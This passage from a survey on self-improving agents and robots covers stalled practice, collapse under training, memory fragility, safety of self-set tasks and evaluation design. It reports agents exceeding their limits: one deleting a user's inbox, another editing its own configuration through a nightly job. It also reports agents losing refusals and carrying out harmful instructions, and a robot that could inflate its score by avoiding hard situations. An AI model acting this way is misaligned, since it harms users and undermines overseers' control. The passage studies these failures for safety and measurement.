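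The most detailed negative result for an embodied agent comes from *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026). In a simulated kitchen, coding agents studied a robot's failures, rewrote its skills and installed new models. People chose the tasks, while the system used the robot's failures to work out which skills to improve. The main task, putting mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, takes about fifteen steps.

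After 123 rounds over several weeks, the robot had never completed the task, or the simpler task of putting an object in a cabinet. It sometimes got an object into the sink, but mostly by accidentally dropping it there.

Nearly all the changes that passed their tests concerned perception, the first step of every task. More than half of the fridge attempts in the later part of the run failed at that step, and almost none got past the fourth. Wang uses a short formula to explain why this keeps practice stuck at the start. If a change raises the success rate of step j by Δp, the success rate of the whole task rises by

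$$\Delta S = (\text{chance of reaching step } j)\times \Delta p \times (\text{chance of finishing after it}).$$

If the robot reaches the grasping step in 5% of attempts and finishes the task after 10% of good grasps, raising the grasp success rate by 20 percentage points would raise overall success by only 0.1 points. The improvement would also be hard to test, because only one attempt in twenty would reach the grasping step. In the actual run, an improved grasping skill performed better in repeated comparisons in new scenes, but the robot completed no tasks in the next five rounds.

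The agents also spent much effort on a weakness they couldn't fix. The robot's vision models could find shelves but couldn't tell which one was the top shelf. The agents could write code, so they wrote geometric rules, which grew to about 3,000 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds. In 27 attempts to fix one recurring failure, they solved the same one of its two recorded scenes every time but never solved the other. A vision-language model that Wang tried directly picked the right shelf in all four recorded views. The agents eventually added such models after a person suggested it, but connected them to code that never called them.

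The system registered eleven new models in the final rounds, but the robot never used any of them. Wang concludes that the number of accepted changes measures "activity, not progress".

Bad records also held the system back. The agents could ask for research into a missing ability, but for much of the run the system mistook some of these requests for code changes, tested them and recorded them as failures. An agent that read this history decided not to ask again. Nachkov and colleagues' agent, by contrast, repeated tasks because it had forgotten doing them. Wang's remedy is to record whether an idea failed its test, couldn't be tested, is still waiting or never ran.

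People repaired the testing and memory code 113 times, about twice for every change the agents got accepted. These repairs all took place during a single run in which the agents' underlying models also changed, so the study can't show how much each problem mattered. It does document in detail how a system can keep passing its own tests while the robot gets no closer to its goal.

### Getting worse with further training

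Besides wasting practice, further training can destroy what an agent has learned. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained language models with up to 7 billion weights on a fixed set of programming problems, using a program to check the answers. In one long run, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 training steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200.

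According to Lin, performance rose and then fell because training first strengthens useful habits and then narrows the model to a few brittle patterns that had earned reward. The set of problems didn't change, so the fall wasn't the forgetting that comes from moving to a new task. The long run used one random seed, but shorter runs with several seeds showed the same rise and fall.

Penalties for drifting too far from a reference version of the model didn't help. After three rounds of training, models with a penalty solved 8% of problems or none, compared with 22% without one. Lin then tried other remedies over ten rounds of 20 steps each:

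| Method (7-billion-weight model) | Solved at the end | 95% interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
| Stopping each round soon after the expected peak | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
| GRPO, which compares attempts at the same problem | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0–28.1% | 3 |

Early stopping and GRPO both look better than basic training, though with so few runs the size of the benefit is uncertain. GRPO kept more of the gain from one round to the next, but performance still fell about 17 points from its peak within a round. One run that combined the methods still collapsed in its last round.

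The evidence for returning to the best earlier version as a remedy is mixed. A model restarted from step 50 of the long run was solving 81% of problems after 20 more steps, while one restarted from step 150 was solving none. Averaged over those 20 steps, the two solved 27% and 24%, so the contrast depends heavily on when Lin measured it. In another experiment, always continuing from the best version led to a final score of 0.4% on Python problems, compared with 24.2% for basic training. Keeping earlier versions is worthwhile, but choosing among them by a single noisy score may select one that scored well by chance.

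A loss of variety may be an early warning sign. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, found that language models could score higher on benchmarks after self-improvement while their answers became less varied and they did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

One safeguard for robots is to limit when new learning takes effect. FIND uses its learned correction only when a second network predicts that it will work better than the original model's movement. Without this check, the robot improved much less. The household agent that Fan and colleagues built also avoided collapse over four nights, but it kept only one edit to its weights, so the result is little evidence of what happens after many edits.

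### Task order and luck

Agents with fixed weights can get worse too, because a bad entry in memory affects later attempts. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two methods that store lessons from past tasks, using agents that did human-written tasks on websites. They ran each experiment three times and also shuffled the tasks into two new orders.

In 17 of 24 comparisons, results varied more from run to run when the agent had memory than when it didn't. On 180 tasks involving the software site GitLab, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 to 7.8 points when the agent used ReasoningBank, the newer of the two memory methods. Each gap is based on only three runs, so it is a rough measure of variation.

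In one case, an agent kept reusing a method that had worked by luck. When a map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated the distance between two places with a formula for the shortest path over the Earth's surface. This occasionally gave an acceptable answer, so the agent saved the formula and reused it. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent later retrieved the formula instead of using the site's route planner.

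Task order mattered even more. In its usual order, WebArena, one of the benchmarks, begins with easy tasks. In that order, ReasoningBank raised success by 1.5 points, which could be chance. In shuffled orders, success was 4.5 points lower than for an agent with no memory. A task setter controls the order of practice, so it could help by putting easy tasks first, but a poor task setter could leave the agent worse off than with no memory.

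Ye and colleagues suspect that vague tasks and missing information about the environment are partly to blame. In one task, the agent was asked for something to relieve teeth grinding. It was meant to find a mouth guard in an online shop, but it recommended seeing a dentist and then stored a lesson about giving medical advice. It also saved advice to use programming interfaces it couldn't access. Giving the memory writer detailed scoring rules, error messages from the website and a list of strategies to avoid recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling. The scores came from the benchmarks' own checks instead of a model judge. Bugs in those checks sometimes marked successes as failures and led to bad lessons, so faulty judging may explain part of the remaining loss.

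### What acting in a world adds

One reply to the worry about familiar tasks is that when an embodied agent acts, it can observe things that no text contained.

The kitchen experiment gives some support for this. The mustard and mayonnaise started out of the robot's view, and the agents' instructions didn't mention this. Once the evaluator reported that the target wasn't visible, the agents requested a model for choosing viewpoints, found a fault in it and built a skill for looking around. By round 16, the robot searched for objects it couldn't see. However, people had to correct the evaluator before the agents could learn to do this.

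A controlled experiment on code shows that running a task can also reveal whether it is worth practising. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short Python programs and predict their output. In some versions, the system added a program to the training data only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With this filter, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%. Without it, accuracy fell below 1%, even when the system rewarded the model only for predicting the true output. The training data had filled up with programs whose output was ambiguous or varied by chance, much like the two shuffled chests in Minecraft.

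Running code can filter out bad tasks, but it doesn't necessarily produce new ideas. Even with this filter, Pu and colleagues found that learning was limited by the model's inability to keep inventing novel problems. Nachkov and colleagues' agent also ran its code, but successfully running a prime number checker gives an agent little reason to try something different next.

An agent also stops getting new information if it keeps doing the same thing in the same environment. Wang's simulator reused four starting scenes per task, and the fridge and cabinet attempts were identical for more than a dozen rounds in a row. The agents kept studying failures they had already seen over twenty times.

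One way to avoid this is for the robot to find things to practise by exploring its surroundings. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes ALAN (2023), a robot that explored two play kitchens by favouring actions that could change objects and whose effects it was unsure about. Such a robot might discover the sticking drawer without being told about it, but if it followed uncertainty alone, it could also be drawn to things that are merely random.

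### Diagnosing a failure

A flat or falling score can have several causes, and the table lists checks that help tell them apart. After the kitchen experiment, Wang proposed the two remedies marked "untested" but has not tried them.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same task keeps returning | Missing or incomplete records | Compare proposals with the log of past attempts | Store the task, action and outcome together |
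| Tasks have new wording but need the same skill | The setter favours familiar tasks | Group tasks by the skills they need | Reward neglected groups or add some human-written tasks |
| New tasks almost always succeed or almost always fail | The setter misjudges the agent's ability | Repeat a sample of tasks and have a person confirm they are possible | Choose by learning progress and retry discarded tasks later |
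| Practised skills improve while others get worse | Practice or the goal is too narrow | Retest skills that the agent hasn't practised recently | Reserve some practice for old skills |
| Changes pass their tests but the whole task still fails | Attempts rarely reach the changed step | Count how many attempts reach each step | Start some practice from later steps (untested) |
| Attempts look identical from round to round | The starting scenes never change | Compare trajectories across rounds | Reserve some practice for new scenes (untested) |
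| Performance rises and then falls | Too much training on the same reward | Test separate tasks throughout training | Stop earlier and keep previous versions |
| Identical set-ups give very different results | Early luck or task order | Repeat the run with several task orders | Check stored lessons before reusing them |

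## Keeping self-set tasks safe

An agent that sets its own tasks can waste time on stalled practice or lose a skill through a bad update. A robot can also break things or injure people, and any agent may become more likely to carry out harmful requests as it learns. The possible harm depends partly on the tasks and partly on what the agent can reach while attempting them.

### What "unbounded" would mean

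People often call self-set practice open-ended or unbounded. In practice, a team can limit at least six things:

| What a team can limit | JARVIS-1 | SIMA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task list | Fixed pool | None, but a prompt steers the task setter |
| World | Minecraft | Games and Genie 3 scenes |
| Actions | Mouse, keyboard and crafting commands | 96 keys, mouse clicks and mouse movements |
| Resources | Memory of a set size | No stated limit |
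| Number of rounds | Practice ends when the memory is full | No stated limit |
| Changes to the learning procedure | None allowed | None described |

Both systems have limits. Wang, Cai and colleagues gave JARVIS-1 a task list it can't extend and a stopping point. SIMA 2's task setter can write any instruction, and *SIMA 2* describes a process that could invent tasks endlessly. But the agent can affect only a game or a generated scene, and it practises for a purpose that people wrote. Google DeepMind also limited early access to a small group of academics and game developers.

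AutoRT, the Google DeepMind robot fleet, had fewer of the limits that matter most for safety. A language model wrote its tasks freely, and the robots attempted them in offices where people were walking around. Feng and colleagues consider self-set tasks harder to engineer than self-updating memory. The obstacles they list include drifting goals, unsafe tasks and the lack of stable rules for when an agent may change what it is doing.

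### How a self-set task can do harm

A task can be harmful in itself, such as picking up a knife near a child. This is the easiest case to guard against, because someone can read the task before the robot starts.

An agent can also cause damage while carrying out a harmless task. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that breaks a vase because it was never taught that vases are fragile. A judge that checks only whether the floor is clean would count this as a success. If the judge also rewarded directness, as SIMA 2's does, it might score the straight path through the vase higher than a detour around it.

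Practice can also produce skills that nobody asked for or tested. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites Ghasemipour and colleagues' block-pushing robots as an example of rapid, unsupervised growth in ability, but this is an overstatement, because people gave those robots the banana they learned to push. The problem could be more serious with a robot that chose its own tasks. If it practised on every latch in a house, it might learn to open the medicine cabinet, and its owners might not think to test for that.

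Finally, an agent can lose safe behaviour it already had. An agent in OpenClaw, a popular software system, had been told to ask before acting on a user's email. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the agent's working memory filled up, the step that shortened the memory dropped this instruction, and the agent began deleting the inbox. The user couldn't stop it remotely. The instruction was lost within one long session, but learning can weaken safe behaviour more permanently.

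### Control against creativity

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that controlling an open-ended system conflicts with the reason for building it. In ordinary training, a designer specifies roughly what they want, such as an accurate classifier, and the program optimises for it. A designer of an open-ended system also has an ideal objective, perhaps a useful and safe robot, but gives the program an indirect incentive, such as seeking novelty, and hopes it leads to that objective. Voyager's aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible is one such incentive.

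A learning agent may acquire incentives of its own. For example, evolution favoured survival and reproduction, and it produced people who feel hunger, which kept their ancestors alive but now contributes to obesity. Each added layer of incentives makes the result harder to steer, and Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy.

Ecoffet and colleagues write that they have few confident recommendations, and their examples include both failures and successes. People released cane toads in Australia to solve a problem, but the toads didn't solve it and did great ecological damage. But breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations, so people can sometimes shape the products of an open-ended process afterwards.

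They also raise a problem specific to learning by trial and error. A system may have to try an action to find out that it is catastrophic. They suggest a simple benchmark in which a program would have to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall.

Sheth and colleagues express the worry in terms of prediction. Let $A_t$ be what the system produces at time t, and let $M_t$ be an observer's model of the system, based on everything up to that time. The function L measures how badly the model predicts an output. The system keeps producing novelty if, for every later time t′, there is a still later time t* at which the old model does worse:

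$$\mathbb{E}[L(M_t, A_{t'})] < \mathbb{E}[L(M_t, A_{t^*})].$$

Their definition of open-endedness also requires that the observer can learn, so that a longer record improves the predictions. A safety check at time t is then a weaker and weaker guide to what comes later. If $R_t(A)$ is the harm that the observer expects from output A, and ε is the most harm they will accept, the check fails when

$$R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \quad\text{but}\quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon.$$

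An agent's tasks can become less predictable without becoming more dangerous. For example, a Minecraft agent could build houses that are each harder to predict than the last without hurting anyone. How much damage a surprise can do depends on the agent's environment and the actions it can take, and people can limit both without limiting the tasks it sets. This is the best argument for sandboxes, which are closed environments where mistakes have no outside effects.

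Sheth and colleagues accept much of this. They would allow more exploration in games and art than in robotics, and they recommend sandboxes while oversight methods mature. They want early safety analysis rather than broad restrictions, which is their reply to critics who say that caution could slow useful work. Many enthusiasts agree with them. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) treats solving the safety problems as a minimum requirement for a system worth building.

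Sheth and colleagues go further and claim that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third. They cite OpenClaw, which reportedly gained over 300,000 users in 60 days while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of add-on skills. One product that grew fast and had poor security doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. A system with few safeguards may become much safer without losing any speed or novelty.

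None of these authors measured whether a sandbox and a limited purpose keep most of the benefit, but the earlier results are encouraging. SIMA 2 learned an unfamiliar crafting menu while practising for a stated purpose, and FIND's robot improved with only eight tasks. However, a robot eventually has to leave the sandbox to be useful, and Ecoffet and colleagues expected many of the near-term risks to come from that step. For example, a robot can't learn to be careful with fragile objects in a simulator that has none.

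### Harmless practice in a simulated household

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on embodied agents. The team had agents complete harmless household tasks in a simulator and store what they learned. It then gave them harmful household instructions and measured how often the agents carried them out, with GPT-4o as the judge. The models' weights never changed, but each agent received the three most relevant pieces of stored experience at each step.

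With a memory built in advance, all seven models carried out harmful instructions more often than they did without one. GPT-4o's rate rose from 21.2% to 29.0%, and the increases across models ranged from 3.3 to 11.9 percentage points. When the agents added to their memory as they went, the rate rose early and didn't come back down on its own.

Longer prompts can make a model behave differently whatever they contain, so the team also tested prompts of the same length with extra system instructions in place of the experience:

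| Model | Harmful instructions carried out without experience | Change with stored experience | Change with an equally long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | +6.7 points | +2.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1% | +6.7 points | −3.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | +7.8 points | 0 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3% | +2.6 points | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | +8.9 points | +0.4 points |

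Stored experience led to more harmful actions than the equally long prompt in every row, by about 7 points on average. This is good evidence that the content of the memory matters.

Zhao and colleagues read cases where the memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Some of the stored experience was harmless where the agent acquired it but dangerous elsewhere, such as how to light something. Other entries were generic routines, like opening a container and putting an object inside. They attribute this to the memory being made up of completed tasks, from which an agent can learn how to proceed but not when to stop.

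That doesn't explain every case. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory mainly helped the agent format its answer correctly, so it could finish a task that formatting errors had blocked. These agents had looked safe partly because they lacked the skill to finish the task. Almost any improvement would have removed that kind of safety, so a team shouldn't rely on it.

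The study shows what learning from experience can do, but it did not test whether an agent would set itself a harmful task, because people chose the practice tasks and wrote the harmful instructions. It also used a simulator, and none of the studies in this section measured whether a physical robot became less safe as it practised. *SIMA 2* reports how training affected the agent's mathematical ability, but not its compliance with harmful instructions.

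### Findings from agents without bodies

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of self-improvement methods, all on language models and software agents. Some of these systems set their own tasks. Models trained with Absolute Zero, in which a model writes and solves its own coding problems, gave fewer safe responses afterwards, and the decline was gradual in longer runs. A computer-using agent called SEAgent, which builds its own curriculum from recent failures, stopped refusing some harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

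The largest drop in refusals came from memory alone. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first, but 54.4% after three rounds of summarising strategies from ordinary programming tasks. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the requests it no longer refused still didn't lead to a successful attack.

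Memory can also make an agent suddenly less safe. In a simulated customer service job, an agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety score collapsed. The test had only ten queries, which is enough to detect a collapse but too few to detect a slow decline.

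Shao and colleagues also studied agents that write and reuse tools, much as Voyager does with its programs. Across eight models, 65.5% of the test cases ended unsafely. The team built each of the 25 cases around a known type of vulnerability, so this isn't the rate to expect in everyday use. But robots could fail in the same way. A program that safely unpacks a trusted file can do damage when the agent reuses it on a malicious one, and a robot's routine for pouring water could be dangerous next to a power strip.

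*SEABench* (2026) found a smaller effect. Agents that had changed themselves failed on safety in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 of 3,435 (24%) for unchanged agents. The benchmark searches for situations that lead to failure, and according to the paper, these may not be typical.

Simple remedies helped only partly in Shao and colleagues' tests. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, which recovered a little over a quarter of the loss. Extra safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. When Zhao and colleagues stored refusals alongside completed tasks, their agents carried out fewer harmful instructions but also refused more harmless ones.

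### AutoRT's written rules

AutoRT's "robot constitution" is a list of rules in the prompt of the language model that proposes tasks. A second prompt with the same rules filters the proposals. The most general rules adapt Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Not injuring a human still comes first, but Ahn and colleagues put the robot's protection of itself ahead of its obedience to people because they thought their robots were more at risk from people's requests than the reverse.

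The other rules are more practical. The robot must not attempt tasks that involve people, animals, sharp objects or electrical equipment. It must not lift anything heavier than a book or try anything that takes two arms.

Ahn and colleagues labelled 259 proposals from 64 scenes and found 31 unsafe or impossible. The filter caught 17 of these. It also rejected 28 of the 228 good proposals, so the share of acceptable tasks rose only from 88% to 93%. All 14 bad tasks it missed were meant for people controlling the robot remotely, who turned them down. The prompt for those tasks asked for complex and creative movements, and the team thinks this demand for variety caused the misses.

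The team then set up five scenes with things the robot should leave alone, including sharp objects, lifelike toy animals and people. They varied the prompt that proposed the tasks and counted how many proposals were acceptable:

| Prompt that proposed the tasks | Acceptable before filtering | Acceptable after filtering with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for unsafe tasks | 13 of 49 (27%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
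| No rules | 9 of 50 (18%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| With the rules | 35 of 50 (70%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

Including the rules in the first prompt made a large difference by itself. The filter worked best on blatantly bad tasks, removing 34 of 36 when the prompt had asked for things like poking a person with a pen. When the first prompt already contained the rules, the filter removed only 10 of the 15 bad tasks that were still proposed. The bad tasks a model proposes despite having the rules are probably the ones a similar model will miss when filtering, so testing a filter on obviously dangerous tasks overstates how well it works.

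The team could also steer the proposals by stating a purpose. With guidance such as "collect gardening tasks", the share of relevant proposals rose from 28% to 61%, while the share the robot could do fell from 83% to 77%. But relevant proposals could still be unsafe. When the purpose was to clean up a mess, one proposal was to unplug a cable from the electronics on a desk, although the rules forbid electrical equipment.

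### Physical limits and human approval

A force limit works even when every language model makes a mistake. AutoRT's robots paused if the force on a joint went above a threshold, stayed inside a mapped area and had a physical stop button. A person had to keep all the robots in sight unless a barrier surrounded them. Staff also removed dangerous objects beforehand, which makes the rule about knives less important.

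These are standard precautions in robotics, and Ahn and colleagues don't report how often each one prevented an accident. The precautions also have obvious gaps. For example, a robot can tip a cup of coffee onto a laptop with very little force and without leaving its area.

Human approval had the best record in the AutoRT tests, since the operators rejected all 14 bad tasks that reached them. However, they checked individual tasks only when they were about to perform the tasks themselves, which was about 4% of attempts. For the rest, one person watched several robots at once and could step in after something had started to go wrong. Approving types of task in advance and asking a person only about new types would take less of people's time than checking every task, but somebody would have to decide what counts as new.

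### Rollback and repeated safety tests

A team can also roll back to an earlier version when a new one behaves unsafely, if it has kept a numbered copy of each. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour two weeks later. A version log would have shown when each instruction appeared, and requiring a person to approve such changes might have prevented the problem.

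Rollback works better when a failure traces back to one bad record. The customer service agent went wrong after one refund, so deleting that record, or restoring the memory from round 50, might well have fixed it. In Zhao and colleagues' household, each stored entry was harmless and the damage came from the accumulated habit of acting, so there was no single record to delete.

The test that triggers a rollback has to measure safety. The household agent that edited its own weights withdrew an edit after a final check of completed tasks and wasted steps. An edit that made the agent finish more tasks by taking more risks could have passed that check. The outside audit that Han and colleagues recommend could cover safety as well as skill.

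Such a test has to be fairly large to detect changes of the size Zhao and colleagues found. Suppose an agent's rate of harmful actions rises from 21% to 29% after an update. With 100 separate instructions before the update and 100 after it, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so an 8-point rise could easily be chance. With 500 before and 500 after, the standard error is under 3 points. Running a test that large after every round is practical in a simulator, but on a robot it would probably have to wait for major updates.

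*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out that a robot with some control over its own experience can get a misleadingly high score by avoiding situations where it is likely to fail. People therefore need to put the robot in those situations and check its physical behaviour as well as its answers to harmful requests. For example, after a robot has spent a week practising with drawers, they could check whether it still stops when someone's hand is in the way.

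## Testing whether the agent has improved

An agent that sets its own tasks can raise its success rate simply by choosing easier ones. If it completed 40% of its tasks last week and 70% this week, it may have learned a lot, or its task setter may have switched from iron tools to wooden ones. The rate can also fall while the agent improves, because a better agent may get harder tasks. Measuring improvement therefore takes a separate test:

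1. Freeze the agent, so that it can't learn during the test.
2. Choose tasks and worlds that played no part in practice.
3. Use a judge that played no part in training.
4. Run the same test on the original agent, and on agents that practised at equal cost on random tasks and on tasks that people chose.
5. Repeat all of this often enough to rule out luck.

### Freezing the agent

Freezing has to cover everything the agent can change, including its weights, memory, skill library and harness. Freezing only the weights would make no difference to Voyager or JARVIS-1, because their weights never change.

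Learning during a test can quickly distort the result. The SIMA Team wanted a baseline from people new to ASKA and Minecraft, but the players picked up the rules and the layout of the world within two or three tasks, so the team measured only their first attempts. These succeeded about 32% of the time on 25 ASKA tasks and 19% on 16 Minecraft tasks.

Some studies deliberately score an agent while it learns. Han and colleagues give the example of RoboFoundry, a robot agent that revises its own program and whose benchmark score includes the attempts it made while doing so. Such a score measures how well the agent performs as it learns, including its early mistakes. It isn't comparable with a score from a test of the frozen agent, which measures what the agent can do once learning has ended.

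### Unseen tasks and fresh worlds

JARVIS-1's tests used fresh worlds but no held-out tasks, so they can't show whether it can make something it has never practised making.

Holding out a single task may not be enough. A diamond axe needs almost the same materials as a diamond pickaxe, so an agent that has practised one has nearly practised the other. A stricter test would exclude all diamond tasks from practice. A task also stops being held out once a team uses its scores to choose between versions of the agent, even if the agent never practised it.

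The language model inside an agent may have learned about a game before the agent played it. For *MINEDOJO*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) collected over 730,000 narrated Minecraft videos, 6,735 wiki pages and 340,000 Reddit posts. An agent placed in a new Minecraft world will still be familiar with the recipes.

ASKA was a better choice in this respect because it went on sale only in June 2024, and the SIMA Team tested their agent on it in 2025. That advantage fades as people write guides to the game and developers train new models on them. A team repeating the experiment with a current model might need a newer game.

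Another option is to create the test from scenes that no model has seen. In *Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent explore ten new simulated scenes and generate tasks from what it found, such as counting objects or walking to one. They cite an estimate that 33.1% of the image and text material in public benchmarks overlaps with training data. Models that did well on public benchmarks did surprisingly badly on basic perception in the new scenes.

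The system generated 87,876 tasks, but many were nearly the same. When GPT-4o wrote the instructions, the largest set without near-duplicates contained about 54% of the tasks on average, compared with 31% without the team's method. The tasks also mostly test seeing, reasoning and finding things, so they would be better for checking a household robot's perception than for checking whether it has learned to cook.

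### A judge from outside training

The same model scored SIMA 2's practice and its final attempts in Genie 3 and on the fixed ASKA tasks, so those scores aren't an independent measure of how much SIMA 2 improved.

The team could instead have asked a panel of people to rate ASKA videos from before and after practice, shown in random order, without telling them which were which. It had already used such panels to rate videos from six other games.

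### Comparisons at equal cost

A team should retest the original agent alongside the new one, because an old score may no longer apply. A game update can make a task easier, and equipment wears out. The robot that hung up an oven mitt got worse over a day although its policy hadn't changed, so a new policy tested that evening would have looked worse than it was.

An agent that beats its original version has benefited from practice, but not necessarily from choosing its tasks well. Testing whether the choice of tasks helped requires comparing the agent with one that practised on random tasks and another that practised on a sequence people wrote. The JARVIS-1 paper reports both comparisons, and the RATs paper compares its formula with random play.

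RoboCoach, a system that uses a world model to guide which skills a robot practises, shows how much it can matter to compare directed training with evenly spread training. According to figures collected by Han and colleagues, its average success on three tasks rose from 13.3% to 75.0% after 150 more human demonstrations, but reached only 30.0% when the demonstrations were spread evenly. If both versions received the same number of demonstrations, about 17 percentage points of the gain came from the extra data and 45 from directing it well.

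Equal resource use is hard to define for robots. Han and colleagues recommend separate limits on the number of actions, robot time, computing for training and for checking, human time, energy and resets. A single total would hide trade-offs, since a method can save robot time by using more human time.

Equal amounts of training data may have taken different amounts of effort to collect. EmbodiRSI, which adapts its data collection to a robot's weaknesses, reached 79.9% in simulation, compared with 59.3% for a fixed collection plan. Both versions trained on 400 trajectories per subtask, but that count includes only the trajectories the system kept. If one version discarded more attempts than the other, it also had more practice.

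### What the measures count

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of attempts that complete a task | Depends on the time limit and the number of retries |
| Distinct items | Different objects the agent has obtained | Small variations count as discoveries |
| Milestones | How far the agent gets along a set sequence, or how soon | Ignores skills outside the sequence |
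| Forward transfer | How much earlier practice helps with a new task | Requires a second agent that learns the task without that practice |
| Forgetting | How much success on an old task falls after later practice | An agent that learned little has little to forget |
| Environments created and solved | New challenges that the system invented and later overcame | Depends on what counts as new |

Even a success rate can mislead without context. Some of SIMA 2's test tasks had time limits as short as three seconds, and experienced players often ran out of time. The players scored higher when the team removed the limits, so the limits had made the agent look closer to human performance than it otherwise would.

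Counting the tasks an agent has completed at least once can be misleading. SIMA 2 completed 26 of 50 Minecraft tasks, each tried from 15 starting configurations. If one success in 15 attempts was enough to count, an agent that succeeded 5% of the time would have a 54% chance of getting credit for a task.

Voyager's main measure was the number of distinct items the agent found, which suits an agent whose purpose is exploration. But a birch door adds as much to this count as a diamond. Wang, Cai and colleagues list groups totalling 190 tasks for JARVIS-1, and 77 of these tasks are wooden items or variants of them, such as boats and signs made from different trees. They avoid most of this problem by reporting each group separately.

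Scoring an agent by milestones gives more credit for difficult progress, but the average time to reach a milestone often leaves out the runs that never reached it. Voyager's figure of 102 rounds for a diamond tool comes from the only one of its three runs that made one, so it is weak evidence of how long the other two would have taken.

Forward transfer and forgetting both require tests at several points during practice. The success rates in this example are invented:

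| Task | Before practice | After practising with drawers | After practising with cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10% | 80% | 60% |
| Stack two cubes | 10% | 25% | 70% |

The robot partly forgot the drawer task while it practised with cubes, and its score on that task fell by 20 points. The average of the two tasks doesn't show this, because it rose from 52.5% to 65%. The table also suggests some forward transfer, since cube stacking improved by 15 points before the robot had practised it.

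Forward transfer can also appear as faster learning. Let A be the average success rate over the whole period in which the robot learns a new task, and A₀ the same average for a robot without the earlier practice. A common measure is

$$\text{forward transfer}=\frac{A-A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

If A is 0.5 and A₀ is 0.3, forward transfer is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The earlier practice closed 29% of the gap between learning from scratch and succeeding from the first attempt. A negative value means the earlier practice hindered learning.

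None of these measures quite captures whether a system keeps inventing worthwhile challenges. POET evolves obstacle courses along with agents to cross them, and for a later version its developers proposed counting the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard when they appeared and that an agent later crossed. The count levels off when the system stops producing new courses or its agents stop learning.

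The count is most useful for following one system over time. Totals from two systems can't be compared if the systems generate different kinds of environment or have different rules for what is too easy. The count may also include courses that the agent has since forgotten how to cross.

### How many runs a test needs

Suppose an agent makes a diamond pickaxe in 3 of 30 runs, a success rate of 10%. The usual 95% margin of error is

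$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times0.9}{30}}\approx 0.11,$$

or about 11 percentage points. Subtracting 11 from 10 gives a negative success rate, which is impossible, because this formula works poorly for rare successes. The Wilson method, which handles them better, gives a range of about 3.5% to 26%. The agent could be nearly useless at the task or succeed a quarter of the time.

| Runs | Margin around a 10% success rate |
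|---|---|
| 30 | 11 points |
| 100 | 6 points |
| 300 | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 2 points |

Wang, Cai and colleagues set a minimum of 30 runs per task for JARVIS-1, although a few of the tasks they list had between 23 and 28. They ran their main diamond tasks hundreds of times. Thirty runs are enough for making sticks, which the agent always managed, but too few for tasks it rarely completes. If practice doubled an agent's success rate from 10% to 20%, the standard error of the difference with 30 runs before and 30 after would be about 9 points, almost as large as the improvement. Fan, Wang and colleagues recommend 100 runs per task, which still leaves a wide margin of error for hard tasks.

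Testing both agents in the same worlds gives a more precise comparison from the same number of runs. Suppose the old agent succeeds in 20 of 100 worlds and the new one in 27, including 15 where both succeed. If the agents had been tested in separate sets of 100 worlds, the standard error of the 7-point difference would be about 6 points. With shared worlds, the difference depends only on the 17 where one agent succeeds and the other fails, and the standard error falls to about 4 points.

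Extra test attempts are less informative when they share a setting. Three hundred attempts in three kitchens can measure an agent's performance in those kitchens precisely, but they show little about how it would perform in a fourth. Two agents with identical set-ups can also end up with different skills after practice, so the team has to repeat the practice, not just the test, to find out whether the practice went well by luck.

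### What four benchmarks test

| Benchmark | Setting | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| MineDojo | Minecraft | A wide range of survival, gathering, crafting, combat and creative tasks |
| Minecraft Universe (MCU) | Minecraft | The same skill under different conditions, and combinations of skills |
| LIBERO | Simulated robot arm | Learning tasks in sequence, with forward transfer and forgetting |
| RoboCasa365 | Simulated kitchens | Many household tasks, the value of earlier training, and learning in sequence |

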